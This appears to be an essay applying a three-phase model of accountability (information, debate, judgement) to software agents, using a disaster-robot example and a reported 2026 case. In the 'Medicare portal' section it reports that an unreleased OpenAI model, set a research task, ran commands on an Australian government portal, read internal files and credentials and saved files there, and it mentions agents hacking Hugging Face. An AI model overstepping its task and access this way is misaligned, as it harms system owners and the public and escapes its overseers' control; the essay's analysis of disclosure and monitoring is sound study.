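In Bovens's account of accountability, an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what a software agent would need to serve as either the actor or the forum. They adopt a division of accountability into three phases.

1. Information: the actor gives an account of what it did.
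2. Debate: the forum asks for more, and the actor answers and defends itself.
3. Judgement: the forum decides whether to impose a sanction, and whether to require a remedy such as compensation or a guarantee against repetition.

To answer well, the agent must have recorded what it knew at each decision, which options it considered, why it chose as it did, and what happened.

In one example, a robot delivering supplies after an earthquake arrives hours late because its map does not show an obstacle. The human operator asks why it did not request a new mapping flight. The robot replies that a rule allows this only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum age to one hour for earthquakes. The robot had followed its rules, and the operator learned from its explanation that one of them was bad.

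Cranefield and Oren hold actors to a standard of adequate performance, whereas meta-reflection requires the best achievable performance. If a taxi driver estimated that a trip would take 20 to 30 minutes and it takes 25, she has nothing to answer for, even if 20 was possible. Under meta-reflection, the same trip would count as a failure if speed were the goal. A driver who did her best and took 50 minutes would meet the meta-reflection standard but may still have to explain herself.

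A sceptic could say that the robot's exchange with its operator is debugging in the form of a conversation. Wounded people got worse while they waited for the supplies, but the robot answers only to the operator. A better process could give the wounded a place on the forum. Cranefield and Oren also propose a testbed to measure, among other things, whether an agent's account soundly explains what it did and whether the agent correctly identifies when to demand an account from another agent. An agent could do well on both measures without answering to anyone it had harmed.

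### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, OpenAI had asked the model, in an internal training and evaluation environment, to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it ran commands on the government system, read internal files and credentials, and saved files there. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patients' records.

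OpenAI answered for this, rather than the agent. On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and began with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learnt of the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address. The information phase therefore started late and bypassed the ministers who would have to answer to the public.

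In the debate phase, the committee asked why. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also explained that staff had thought of it as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He accepted that the company's response was not good enough. Judgement was still to come after the hearing. The government was considering whether to make reporting of such incidents mandatory and whether the breach had violated Australian law.

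Kwon admitted that the breach should not have happened and apologised for the slow response. He also named changes that the committee could check. OpenAI would notify those affected at once, even with partial information, and it now monitored models in real time during training. KBC reports that this had already allowed OpenAI to alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

The agent could not have taken Kwon's place, even if it had explained its actions better. It had no authority to commit OpenAI to any of these changes, and if the committee had somehow banned it, the company could have run another model in the same environment. The agent could still have been a useful witness, because its log might show what it tried and what its instructions did not cover.

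Better self-monitoring might also have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner. OpenAI found it while reviewing training incidents, after the news that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not emailed the agency. If the agent had reported in June that it had exceeded its task, OpenAI could have found the breach at least six weeks earlier. But people at OpenAI already knew about the breach during the further delay between August and 10 September. The agent could have shortened that delay only if OpenAI had allowed it to contact the Australians itself.
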